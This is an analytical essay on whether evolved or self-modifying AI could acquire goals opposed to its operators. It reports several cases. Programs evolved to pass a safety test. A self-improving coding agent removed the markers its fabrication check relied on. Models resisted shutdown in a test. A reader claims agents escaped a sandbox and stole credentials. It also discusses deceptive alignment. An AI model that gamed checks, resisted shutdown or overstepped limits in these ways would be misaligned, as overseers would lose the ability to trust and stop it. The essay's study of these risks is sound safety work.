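| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

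The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program's length apart, so a copy lands in the right place. With that adjustment, guessing needed about one-fiftieth as many programs as interaction. Guessing also did better than interaction when the team changed only one byte in 200 at a time instead of writing new programs.

Interaction was still necessary for a takeover, since a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to put its copies. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled any interaction that built long copied sequences from shorter ones. Self-replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. For the second premise, how self-replicators spread matters more than how they originate, and the newer study does not overturn the original finding about spread.

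How easily self-replicators arise depends heavily on the language. One in 29 million is close to the odds of guessing three particular bytes (one in 17 million), so this language must contain a huge number of strings that copy themselves. The shortest self-replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and 25 bytes long in a variant of SUBLEQ. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10^60 attempts, though other strings would presumably copy themselves too. The researchers saw no self-replicators arise in either version after billions of executions, but when they planted one, its copies quickly filled the memory in many runs.

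Self-replicators also arose from random code run on a software emulation of the Z80, a real 8-bit microprocessor. The early ones copied themselves by pushing values onto the stack, a region of memory for temporary storage. Later ones used an instruction that copies a block of memory, and they displaced the early ones in most runs. Better copiers took up more of the space even though the researchers had not rewarded better copying.

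The layout of the world affects how fast a self-replicator spreads. If any two of 131,072 programs can meet, a self-replicator that doubles in number every round could fill the memory in 17 rounds. If the programs instead sit on a square grid and each can reach only two cells away, a self-replicator that starts in the middle would need at least 90 rounds to reach the edges, which gives an operator more time to notice it.

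### Robots that hid the food

Robots evolved by Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and Laurent Keller exploited one another's signals, much as programs in Tierra exploited one another's code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 first-hand accounts by researchers, describes both experiments. The robots, some real and some simulated, had a blue light that they could switch on. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only from close by. The experimenters scored the robots on finding the food and avoiding the poison, and the scores determined which ones reproduced.

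The experimenters bred the robots by score, but the score did not measure how robots used their blue lights, so that use could evolve in whatever way earned a robot more points. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* notes that the set-up did not particularly encourage communication, yet robots that could signal became significantly better at the task. When the experimenters set up conditions that should favour altruism, robots lit up after reaching the food, which guided others to it.

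When the robots competed, a signal at the food could help rivals, so the experimenters expected them to leave their lights off. Some robots instead lit up at the food as before but drove behind it, where the others could not see the light. In other experiments, after some robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to show blue at the poison.

Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, report that simple robots controlled by a small neural network with random mutations can evolve cooperation, pursuit and even altruism in a few hundred generations. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of animal behaviour, concludes that behaviour that works as deception can appear at low levels of complexity. A robot that misleads others by flashing blue beside poison need not have any notion of their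 beliefs. Its ancestors scored better than their rivals when they flashed there, which is enough to explain the behaviour.

The conflict here was between robots, and nothing they did harmed the experimenters' interests. But when a designer scores agents individually and lets them compete, selection can favour misleading signals even if signalling is not part of the score.

### The programs that passed Ofria's test

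Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, encountered misleading behaviour that affected him directly while using Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves much as in Tierra. A program that performs certain logical tasks on numbers it receives, such as checking whether two are equal, gets extra processor time and so copies itself faster. People choose which tasks earn the bonus, so Avida mixes breeding with open selection.

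Ofria wanted to know how programs evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. Programs also spread when they got better at the tasks, which was unrelated to his question and made it harder to study. He decided to remove every mutation that sped up replication. Each time a mutation occurred, his system paused the run, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself there. The system deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent and otherwise left it in the population.

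Replication rates should therefore have stopped rising, and they did for a while before climbing again. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria was baffled until he noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. The system kept them because they appeared not to replicate faster than their parents. In the main population, they received other numbers, performed the tasks and multiplied.

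The population adapted to the test as part of its environment, which did not require the programs to know they were being tested. Ofria's rule removed mutants that copied themselves faster when given the test's inputs, but spared those that copied faster only outside the test. Any program with this second kind of mutation had a large advantage over rivals that were not getting faster.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one, so that programs could no longer distinguish between them. This helped, but replication still sped up because programs now performed a task only some of the time, at random. A program that performed it half of the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. Since the system tested programs only when they mutated, a mutant that passed once could leave exact copies that were never tested. How quickly such mutants take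 over depends on the share of them that the test misses.

He finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. His system instead tracked how fast each lineage replicated in the main population and deleted any program there that would otherwise have outreproduced its ancestors. Programs could therefore no longer escape deletion by replicating slowly only during a test.

This is probably the most instructive case for the dispute. The operator deliberately built the deletion rule to keep replication from speeding up, and twice the population evolved to replicate faster anyway. However, the account is the operator's own recollection, and it gives no figures for how many generations the evasion took or how many runs it occurred in. It shows that a population can adapt to a safety test, but it provides no estimate of how often that would happen.

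### Other ways of gaming a score

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one project, the faulty program was supposed to sort lists, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another project, the score compared a program's output with the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring routine gave every candidate a perfect score when there were no answers to compare against.

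The deletion benefited the whole population, so programs that did nothing scored as well as the one responsible. That makes it a poor example of selection for tampering. It also means that nobody could identify the responsible program from the scores alone.

Peter Krcah's attempt to evolve simulated creatures that jump shows why correcting a scoring rule once may not be enough. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. So that being tall would no longer help, he then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold, but they were long poles with a heavy block at the top. They toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air without jumping.

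Even if a fitness score has no loophole, selection also favors traits that help programs survive the copying process. In early experiments, evolving programs kept growing, although extra length earned no points. Most of the added code did nothing. A random change in a program full of useless code will probably hit the useless part and leave the offspring working, so longer programs had more healthy descendants. In a different experiment, the programs could evolve their own mutation rate, which researchers expected to speed up improvement. Selection instead switched mutation off, because most mutations do harm in the short run, and the programs stopped improving.

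Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 cases from 90 that researchers sent in after a call for surprising stories, so the collection can't be used to estimate what share of experiments go wrong. But they consider the most common source of surprise in their field to be a mismatch between what people meant to select and what they selected. They add that in the GenProg projects, better scoring or bans on certain behaviour eventually produced programs that worked.

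### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with one coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gave it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent could edit this code, but the language model stayed the same throughout.

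In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent and discards it if it does not run or can no longer edit code. Otherwise, the system adds it to the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later improvement may build on it.

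After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of making changes to real Python software, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included better editing tools and ways to handle long inputs. The system did worse when Zhang and colleagues had a fixed agent write all the changes, and also when they removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version. Language models may have seen SWE-bench problems in training, which would inflate the scores, but that alone would not explain the improvement, because the same model powered the first agent and the last.

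These runs breed agents by score, although writers disagree over whether an agent that edits its own code remains fully under human control. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change how parents were chosen or how the archive worked. Some later systems have loosened these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Hyperagents among those that make the modification procedure itself editable. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses whole branches of the family tree to guide its search, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). That would make an agent's value depend partly on its descendants, which is closer to biological fitness.

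This system also gamed its evaluation. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that agents sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, for instance by writing a log of tests they had never run. They asked the system to reduce such claims and wrote a check that used special markers in the logs to tell real tool use from invented use. One variant got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. Without the markers, the check could not detect false claims, and the underlying fault remained.

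This resembles the deleted answer files in GenProg, but there random mutation produced the deletion by chance. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model that had been given the instructions wrote the edit, and the edit scored well. A capable language model can therefore find in one step a loophole that random mutation might need many generations to reach. The result is also harder to attribute to evolution, because a language model might game this kind of check without any selection among variants.

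The same caution applies more strongly to *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which studied agents that change through their own experience, for example by adding to a memory of past tasks or writing tools for later use. The paper calls such changes "misevolution" when they cause unintended harm. In its tests, agents became less safe as their memories grew, and some created or reused tools with security weaknesses. This happened even with agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time.

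An accumulating memory can cause harm. Suppose an agent stores a successful task in which it skipped a permission check. When it later looks up what worked before, it skips the check again, and each success adds another such example. This can happen with a single agent that has no rivals. "Evolving" in the study's sense covers any change through experience, so its results are evidence that self-modifying agents can drift away from safe behaviour, but only weak evidence about selection, the subject of the second premise.

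### Confinement, size and goals

Most of these programs could affect little outside the run. Ray's ran only on a simulated computer whose machine language no real processor can run, so on the real machine they were just data, like the text in a word processor. He chose this partly for safety, because he thought programs that evolved in real machine code could become viruses that kept changing and so would be hard to eradicate. He also doubted that real machine code could evolve much, for the same reason Farmer and Belin gave for computer viruses.

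The Z80 runs make that second reason less reassuring, because a real processor's instructions supported self-replicators and several rounds of improvement. But the researchers had set up the emulator so that a stray memory address always pointed back into the program's own small space, which prevented many of the crashes that random code would otherwise cause. Ray himself later wanted a larger habitat for Tierra, and the literary scholar Katherine Hayles recounts that in 1994 he suggested releasing it on the Internet so that it could "breed" there.

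Confinement protects the outside world from an evolved program, but it does not make the operator's measurements reliable. GenProg's confinement had a small exception, because a candidate program could reach the files containing the answers used to grade it, and it deleted them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents worked under human oversight in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but the variant that removed the markers defeated the check without leaving the sandbox.

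Most of the evolved programs were also tiny. Tierra's parasites had a few dozen instructions, and the robots' networks were simple. The operators could stop a run, read the code and change the rules, and Ofria eventually got the experiment he wanted. Only the coding agents had much general ability, which came from a language model that evolution had not produced. None of these experiments tested whether an evolved system could defeat a competent operator who was trying to stop it.

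Gaming a score does not show that a system has a goal, let alone one opposed to its creators. The program that returned an empty list did so regardless of its input. If the researchers had added a test for the length of the output, the program would have kept returning an empty list and failed. A system that had a high score as its goal would have tried something else. The variant that removed the markers is harder to classify, because the model that wrote the edit could read both the task and the rule that the edit broke. One edit is not enough to tell whether the model was pursuing the score or had produced a plausible change that happened to defeat the check.

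## Do evolved systems acquire goals of their own?

The argument's third premise is that selection leaves systems with goals whose pursuit helped their ancestors reproduce. This premise concerns systems that learn or plan, so Tierra's parasites and the program that returned empty lists can't support it. They only followed routines that happened to multiply. Humans are the best-known evolved example, and a few simulations have let goals evolve in much simpler agents.

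### Why selection need not produce a wish to reproduce

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) uses the example of taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, so people who enjoyed them ate better and left more children. People today still enjoy them, even in rich countries, where calories are so plentiful that extra ones are often harmful. Someone who aimed to spread their genes would never eat a biscuit unless starving. People eat biscuits anyway because they evolved a liking for sugar rather than the aim of spreading their genes.

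The title comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology. They wrote that organisms carry out their adaptations, which are traits that spread because they helped ancestors reproduce, instead of working out what would maximise their fitness. In a longer version of the passage, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that natural selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and fit the individual's behaviour to that situation. A gene is common today because its past carriers had children, and it may have quite different effects when circumstances change.

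Contraception is a clearer example than biscuits. Selection gave people sexual desire, and for most of history that desire led to children whether or not anyone wanted them. People who use contraception satisfy the desire but prevent reproduction, which is the reason the desire evolved. They understand how reproduction works, so a misunderstanding doesn't explain why their goals differ from maximizing fitness. Many people want children, but very few want as many as possible.

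The gap may not last. If some inherited traits make people more likely to want children as an end in itself, those traits should now spread. But the contraceptive pill has existed for fewer than three human generations, too short a time for selection to have had much effect. Three generations in the example run take three minutes, so selection there could soon correct a goal that had stopped leading to copies. That correction would end if the operator switched copying off.

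Contraception shows that a capable evolved system can pursue its proxy goals at the expense of reproduction, the only thing that selection rewarded. It doesn't show that evolved goals turn against a creator, because nobody designed human beings by evolving them.

### Simulations in which goals evolve

An animal that learns by trial and error needs a way to judge which results are good. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, call this its motivation system. An animal could learn part of its motivation system, but it would need another motivation system to guide that learning, so at least one must be inherited. This gives the third premise some support, since a population that evolves trial-and-error learning must also evolve an inherited standard of success.

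*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a simulated population in which each agent inherited two neural networks. An action network chose what the agent did, and an evaluation network scored the agent's situation. The evaluation network stayed fixed throughout the agent's life, while the action network changed to repeat actions that had led to better scores. Ackley and Littman did not specify which situations should score well. An agent with a misleading evaluation network learned bad habits and was less likely to leave offspring.

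In Ackley and Littman's simulation, populations that combined learning with evolution survived to the end more often than those with only one of the two, although the paper reports no statistical tests of the comparison. When Ackley and Littman ran one thriving population far past the original time limit, it eventually died out. Inherited goals can therefore serve a population well for a long time without guaranteeing its survival.

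Batali and Grundy point out that the evaluation network's task was easy because it received signals for the agent's health and energy, the two quantities that decided which agents died and which reproduced. In their own simulations, an agent received only the number of its current state, written in binary, and nothing marked which features of that state mattered for fitness. Some populations still evolved motivation systems accurate enough for learning to improve behaviour, though others did not. The evolved systems also tended to misrepresent their worlds in systematic ways, and these distortions often made the agents behave better.

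One of their worlds shows how a wrong evaluation can survive. Each state is a row of four binary digits, and each action flips one of them. An agent gains a point of fitness on reaching a state with two 1s, loses a point on reaching one with three or four 1s, and gets nothing for zero or one. Since every flip changes the number of 1s, an agent does best by alternating between states with one 1 and states with two.

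Suppose an agent earns a reward only in states with two 1s, but inherits a motivation system (invented here for illustration) that rates states with one 1 at 5, states with two at 1, and all others at 0. The agent always takes the action that leads to the highest-rated state. From two 1s it can reach only one or three, so it goes to one. From one 1 it can reach only zero or two, so it goes to two. It behaves perfectly, even though it rates a state that earns nothing five times as highly as one that earns a reward. Selection cannot remove this error, because the agent never has to choose between those two kinds of state. If somebody added an action that left the state unchanged, the agent would stay at one 1 forever and earn nothing.

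An operator would have the same difficulty, and could not tell which state the agent rated higher even after watching it for a million steps in its original world.

### The best reward to inherit

Evolved goals might differ from fitness merely because evolution is imprecise. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show that a perfect search would often choose a different goal too. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to collect as much of it as it can. They asked which reward an agent should inherit if the aim is to make it as fit as possible. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is:

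r∗ = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

- **A** is the agent, including its senses and its method of learning but not its reward.
- **r** is a reward function, a rule that turns what the agent has seen and done into a number. **R** is the set of reward functions the agent could have.
- **E** is an environment, drawn at random from a distribution **P**.
- **h** is the history of one whole life, which results when agent A learns from reward r in environment E.
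- **F(h)** is the fitness of that life, such as the number of offspring.
- **𝔼** is the average over environments and lives, and **arg max** picks the r that makes this average largest.

The agent tries to maximise its reward function r and never uses the fitness function F. The set R of possible reward functions includes one that rewards exactly what F measures, so the best function in R does at least as well as this "fitness-based" one. How much better it does depends on the agent's limitations.

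In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps in a small grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only when standing on it. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten. The bird planned its moves from a model of the world that it built as it went along, but it had no memory of where it had looked.

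The candidate rewards had two parts:

reward = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part rewards novelty, since it is zero if the bird has just done so and approaches 1 as c grows.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
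| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its life. Its model predicted worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck there. The best reward function mostly rewarded novelty. Under it, an action the bird had not taken for ten steps earned 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, six times the reward for eating a worm. This bird ate a worm about every 24 steps. If the average step earned even 0.5 for novelty, eating supplied only about 1 per cent of its total reward. It would probably keep patrolling the corridors if the worms ran out.

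In another experiment, agents could open boxes, but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave hungry agents slightly more reward while a box was half open, so they spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready when food appeared. Someone who watched only that half would have seen no connection between the agents' goal and their success.

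These experiments show which rewards selection would favour, but not whether an evolving population would reach them. Singh and colleagues found the rewards by having a computer test many candidates, 54,000 in the box experiment. They defined fitness as food eaten, and no agent reproduced.

### When wanting descendants would pay

Proxy goals make up for what an agent doesn't know. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood how its world works would do strictly better with the goal of having as many descendants as possible than with goals such as eating and having sex. On this view, people lack that goal because our ancestors knew too little to use it well.

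That weakens the comparison with humans if the example run starts from trained language models, which have already read about copying, processor time and natural selection. Suppose one agent seeks processor time for its own sake and another seeks copies of itself. They behave alike as long as processor time leads to copies. If the operator changes the rules so that memory leads to copies instead, the agent that wants copies can switch to seeking memory at once, while the other keeps collecting processor time. Frequent rule changes could therefore favour agents that explicitly want to reproduce. This is only a prediction, but the adaptation-executer argument doesn't guarantee that evolved AI won't want to replicate, because it depends on our ancestors' ignorance of natural selection.

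Even without interference from an operator, what it takes to succeed changes as rivals evolve. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, note that this leaves inherited rewards with no fixed point to settle at. They avoided the problem by writing the reward themselves, basing it on the survival and reproduction of the genes an agent carries, including copies in its relatives. In two simple simulated worlds, this produced agents that survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. A designer can therefore build an agent that pursues reproduction fairly directly, but its goal then comes from the designer, not from selection.

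Learning can also turn an agent away from reproduction. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) raise this possibility for simulated agents that learn how strongly to prefer each action, including mating. If mating brings less reward than eating, an agent may learn to stop mating. Its lineage then ends, so a population under open selection should contain few such agents. New ones could keep appearing, however, whenever the world offered an activity more rewarding than mating.

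### Hubinger's account of learned objectives

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more general version of the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. They call a process that searches through possible systems, such as evolution or machine-learning training, the base optimiser. If this process produces a system that is itself an optimiser, they call that system a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

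*Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea using biological evolution. Early evolution installed behaviour directly, such as growing towards light. Later it gave animals drives such as hunger and left them to work out how to satisfy them. For example, no gene makes a hungry person take a slice of Swiss cheese from the fridge, so the person has to work out how to do that.

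The mesa-objective may differ from what the base optimiser selected for, because selection acts on behaviour and many objectives can produce the same behaviour. In the example run, one agent might aim to hold processor time, another to make copies and a third to keep its own program running, yet all three might leave equally many copies for thousands of generations. They would behave differently only when their objectives favoured different actions, for instance if the operator offered more processor time in exchange for an end to copying.

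Selection may not produce an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues expect one mainly where a system meets many different situations, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of ready-made responses. But searching takes time, and in the example run a slow agent leaves fewer copies. If the agents' world contains nothing but memory to fill, selection should favour fixed routines, which would make the third premise false for that run.

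Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a system does what its selectors want only so that they won't change it. The system would need an objective that extends beyond the current round, some understanding of how selection works, and an expectation that it will eventually stop. The Avida programs that passed Ofria's test had none of these. Behaviour that defeats a test is therefore weak evidence of a hidden objective, unless the system could have understood the test. The 2019 paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how likely deceptive alignment is.

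### Objections to the human-evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and others treat human evolution as evidence about how AI training will turn out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares give the example of the human taste for sugar, which eventually led people to make sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. They argue that nobody could have predicted this from what evolution selected for, and that the goals of trained AI systems will be similarly hard to predict.

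Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to AI safety, objected to such comparisons in *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021). He argues that evolution found the brain's learning method by blind search, whereas engineers themselves write the learning methods of AI systems. He therefore compares evolution to the engineers' work, and training an AI system to what one person learns in a lifetime. He still thinks AI could be unsafe, because people could easily give a learning system the wrong rewards.

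Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, made a related case in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Evolution can change a person's values only indirectly, through genes that set up the brain and its basic rewards, whereas training adjusts the parameters of the network that produces the behavior. Pope also denies that people in the Stone Age and people today are like one AI system before and after its release. People today grew up with ice cream, found it rewarding and learned to want it. They are different learners from Stone Age people and had different experiences, so their liking for ice cream does not show how a finished system behaves in a new setting.

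These are good reasons to be cautious about applying the human case to ordinary AI training. In the example run, though, blind evolutionary search designs the agents, so Byrnes's objection doesn't apply. How far Pope's objection applies depends on what the agents inherit.

If an agent's network is fixed at birth, as in Schmidgall and Hays's experiments, selection acts directly on the network that produces its behaviour. The agent does not learn during its lifetime, so in this respect it is closer to a trained network than to a person. If agents inherit an evaluation network and learn from it, as in Ackley and Littman's simulation, they have the same two levels as humans, and the comparison fits well. Pope's point about ice cream then gives the operator reason for caution. What a learning agent comes to want depends on what it encounters as well as what it inherits, so a change in the simulated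 world could change the agents' goals within one generation, without any mutation.

A run that starts from language models combines training with selection. In the first generation, the agents' dispositions come from training on human writing, and the critics' objections apply in full. Selection may never change most of those dispositions if only the agents' instructions and notes can vary, but it can change more of them with each generation if the parameters vary too.

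Even if an AI system really evolves, humans are an imperfect guide to the goals it might acquire, because our ancestors had bodies, families and long childhoods, and the agents in the example run have none of these. The small simulations are more like the example run than human evolution is, though their agents are far simpler than the run's.

### Boudry on interests and goals

The philosopher Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that AI wants "nothing much". He thinks people confuse two things that are both called "goals". Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context and belong to a self that tries to preserve itself, whereas digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context, and they do nothing without a request. Following the engineer Eric Drexler, Boudry adds that many AI products are loose collections of models that run briefly for particular tasks,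 so there is no lasting agent that could have drives.

He applies the same test to deception. A moth whose wing markings fool predators understands nothing, but the genes for the markings spread because predators fall for them. He calls this feedback a "locus of interest". A language model in use lacks this feedback, because its future spread does not depend on whether a particular lie succeeds, so on his view it only appears to deceive.

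Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied that deception already emerges from training and could soon give AI systems leverage over people. Séb Krier of Google made a similar complaint to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It answered that engineers at AI companies speak of their systems' motivations because this helps predict what the systems will do. Boudry objects that this answer assumes there is no other way to describe AI behaviour.

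Readers of Boudry's essay raised a harder case, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. One reader writes that a system of agents running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and continued the attack over a weekend without human help. The reader concludes that an AI system can act against people without malice if it is very good at whatever it is optimising. Boudry could still say that the agents did not start because of any drive of their own, since people had built and started them. But on the reader's account, the agents took steps that nobody had ordered, and they could do so without their future copies being at stake.

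Boudry's feedback loop is a reasonable test for evolutionary interests but a poor test for goals, because a planning program can represent a target and work towards it without ever reproducing. His argument also offers no reassurance about simulated evolution, since the example run contains the loop that he finds missing from current AI. He accepts that natural selection in the wild could create unified systems with drives and an instinct for self-preservation "after millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". The example run would complete its first million rounds in just under two years. However, no experiment has yet produced such a unified system. The simulations show only that separate proxy goals can evolve.

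### Harm without goals

Boudry also concedes that a virus can do great damage even though it may not "want" to kill anyone, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's example of rabies shows how simple such a virus can be. It has five genes, and nothing in it represents an animal, a bite or an infection. Yet it travels along the nerves to the brain, often makes the infected animal aggressive, and gathers in the animal's saliva, so that a bite passes it on. Variants that caused more biting left more copies.

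The virus has interests in Boudry's sense, since its future numbers depend on what it does to its host, but it has no goal. A population in the example run could likewise harm its operators without having a goal. The third premise would then be false of that population and the argument for opposed goals would fail, but the operators would still have a serious problem. Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that viruses often become less deadly over time, but they can still kill individual hosts.

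Whether the agents have goals matters most when somebody tries to stop them. If an operator blocks the usual way of obtaining processor time, agents without goals can get around the block only if a mutation happens to help. If one copy in a million carries the right mutation, and the run makes 10,000 copies a minute, the first such agent appears after about 100 minutes on average. If the workaround needs three such mutations in the same copy, the average wait is about 190 million years. An agent that has processor time as a goal and can plan might find the same workaround in seconds.

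The operator can tell selection from planning by how the agents get round the block. If one agent finds a way round and the method then spreads only among its descendants, mutation and selection are enough to explain it. If many unrelated agents that do not share code find different ways round within a minute, they are probably planning.

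## When would evolved goals conflict with the creators' interests?

The fourth premise is that an evolved system's goals can conflict with its creators' interests. A system could have goals of its own without ever getting in anyone's way. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that both sides agree uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat and dispute only how close that threat is. Their agreement doesn't explain how a program that evolved inside a simulation could come into conflict with people outside it.

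### Goals about a closed world

The simulated bird in Singh and colleagues' experiment could only move around a small grid and eat worms. It could not have had a goal about the experimenters, because it perceived nothing outside the grid, and its liking for novelty did them no harm.

A goal of this kind affects people only if something connects the simulated world with theirs. One connection is a resource that exists in both. The worms in a grid exist only in the simulation, but a real computer has to supply processor time and memory. An agent in the example run that seeks processor time therefore seeks something its operator may also want, even if the agent represents it only as a number. Another connection is the operator's interference. When she deletes agents or stops the run, she changes the agents' world, and they can adapt to the change without any idea of its cause, as bacteria adapt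 to antibiotics.

These connections open three routes to conflict, which make very different demands on the system.

| Route | Conditions | Planning needed? | Knowledge of the outside needed? | Reproduction needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown because it would defeat a goal | A goal that shutdown would frustrate, and an action that makes shutdown less likely | Yes | Yes, about shutdown and its causes | No |
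| Competing with people for computation or energy | A shared supply, and a way to take more of it | No | No | No, but reproduction is enough |
| Descending from survivors of deletion | Repeated, incomplete deletion, and inherited differences in surviving it | No | No | Yes |

### Resisting shutdown

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they have unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which restates his argument, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so if it chooses actions by their expected results, it will try to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it expects its owner to keep trying, it has a reason to murder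 the owner, since nothing in its goal counts against doing so. It also has a reason to copy itself to other machines, so that it can keep playing if one copy is destroyed. Unlike Omohundro's robot, which would copy itself as part of a plan, agents in the example run copy themselves from the start and need no plan to do so.

The robot is comparing expected values. Suppose an agent expects to gain 1,000 units of processor time if the run continues and none if it stops. An action that lowers the chance of a stop from 50 to 10 per cent is worth 400 units to the agent, so it should take that action unless it would lose more than 400 units by doing so. This reasoning applies only if the agent knows that the run can stop, can affect the decision, and has a goal that extends far enough into the future. If the population in the example run replaces itself every minute, an agent lasts about a minute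 on average. An agent that wants processor time only for itself then loses almost nothing if the operator stops the run tomorrow. It has a reason to resist only if its goal also covers its descendants or something else that outlasts it.

Evolution would not necessarily prepare agents to resist shutdown. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro observed that competition removes only the kinds of irrational behaviour that rivals are currently exploiting. A population that has never faced a shutdown has not been selected to handle one, so any resistance would have to come from a general ability to plan.

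In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad objects that a system may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for people's wishes, may count against preserving itself. Staying switched on could help with one goal and hinder the rest. He adds that arguments about existential risk depend on systems resisting shutdown specifically when their actions would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the leading defences of the claim that most agents would seek power do not establish a version strong enough to support fears of human disempowerment.

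In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in that idea but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. In the example run, whether extra memory gives an agent more power than extra processor time depends on what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, a chance that a confined agent doesn't have.

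These objections weaken predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken the fourth premise, which requires only that conflict be possible. Thorstad's point about mixed goals applies to some evolved systems more than others. Agents that evolved from nothing in a closed world have no concept of people, so they can neither respect people's wishes nor deliberately resist an operator. Agents that start as copies of a language model already know about operators and off-switches, and start with whatever respect for instructions their training gave them.

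Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to request the next problem, they stopped resisting.

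Much of the resistance may therefore have come from models trying to finish a task under unclear instructions. None of these models came from a population of self-replicators, so the test is evidence about how a run seeded with language models might begin, but not about how selection would change them afterwards.

### Competing for computation and energy

Suppose the operator runs 100 of her own programs on the same computer as the agents, and the computer gives every program an equal slice of time. If there are 100 agents, her programs get half the time. If the agents multiply to 10,000, her programs get about 1 per cent. The agents, like the self-copying program of 1988, don't need a plan or even a goal to take the rest.

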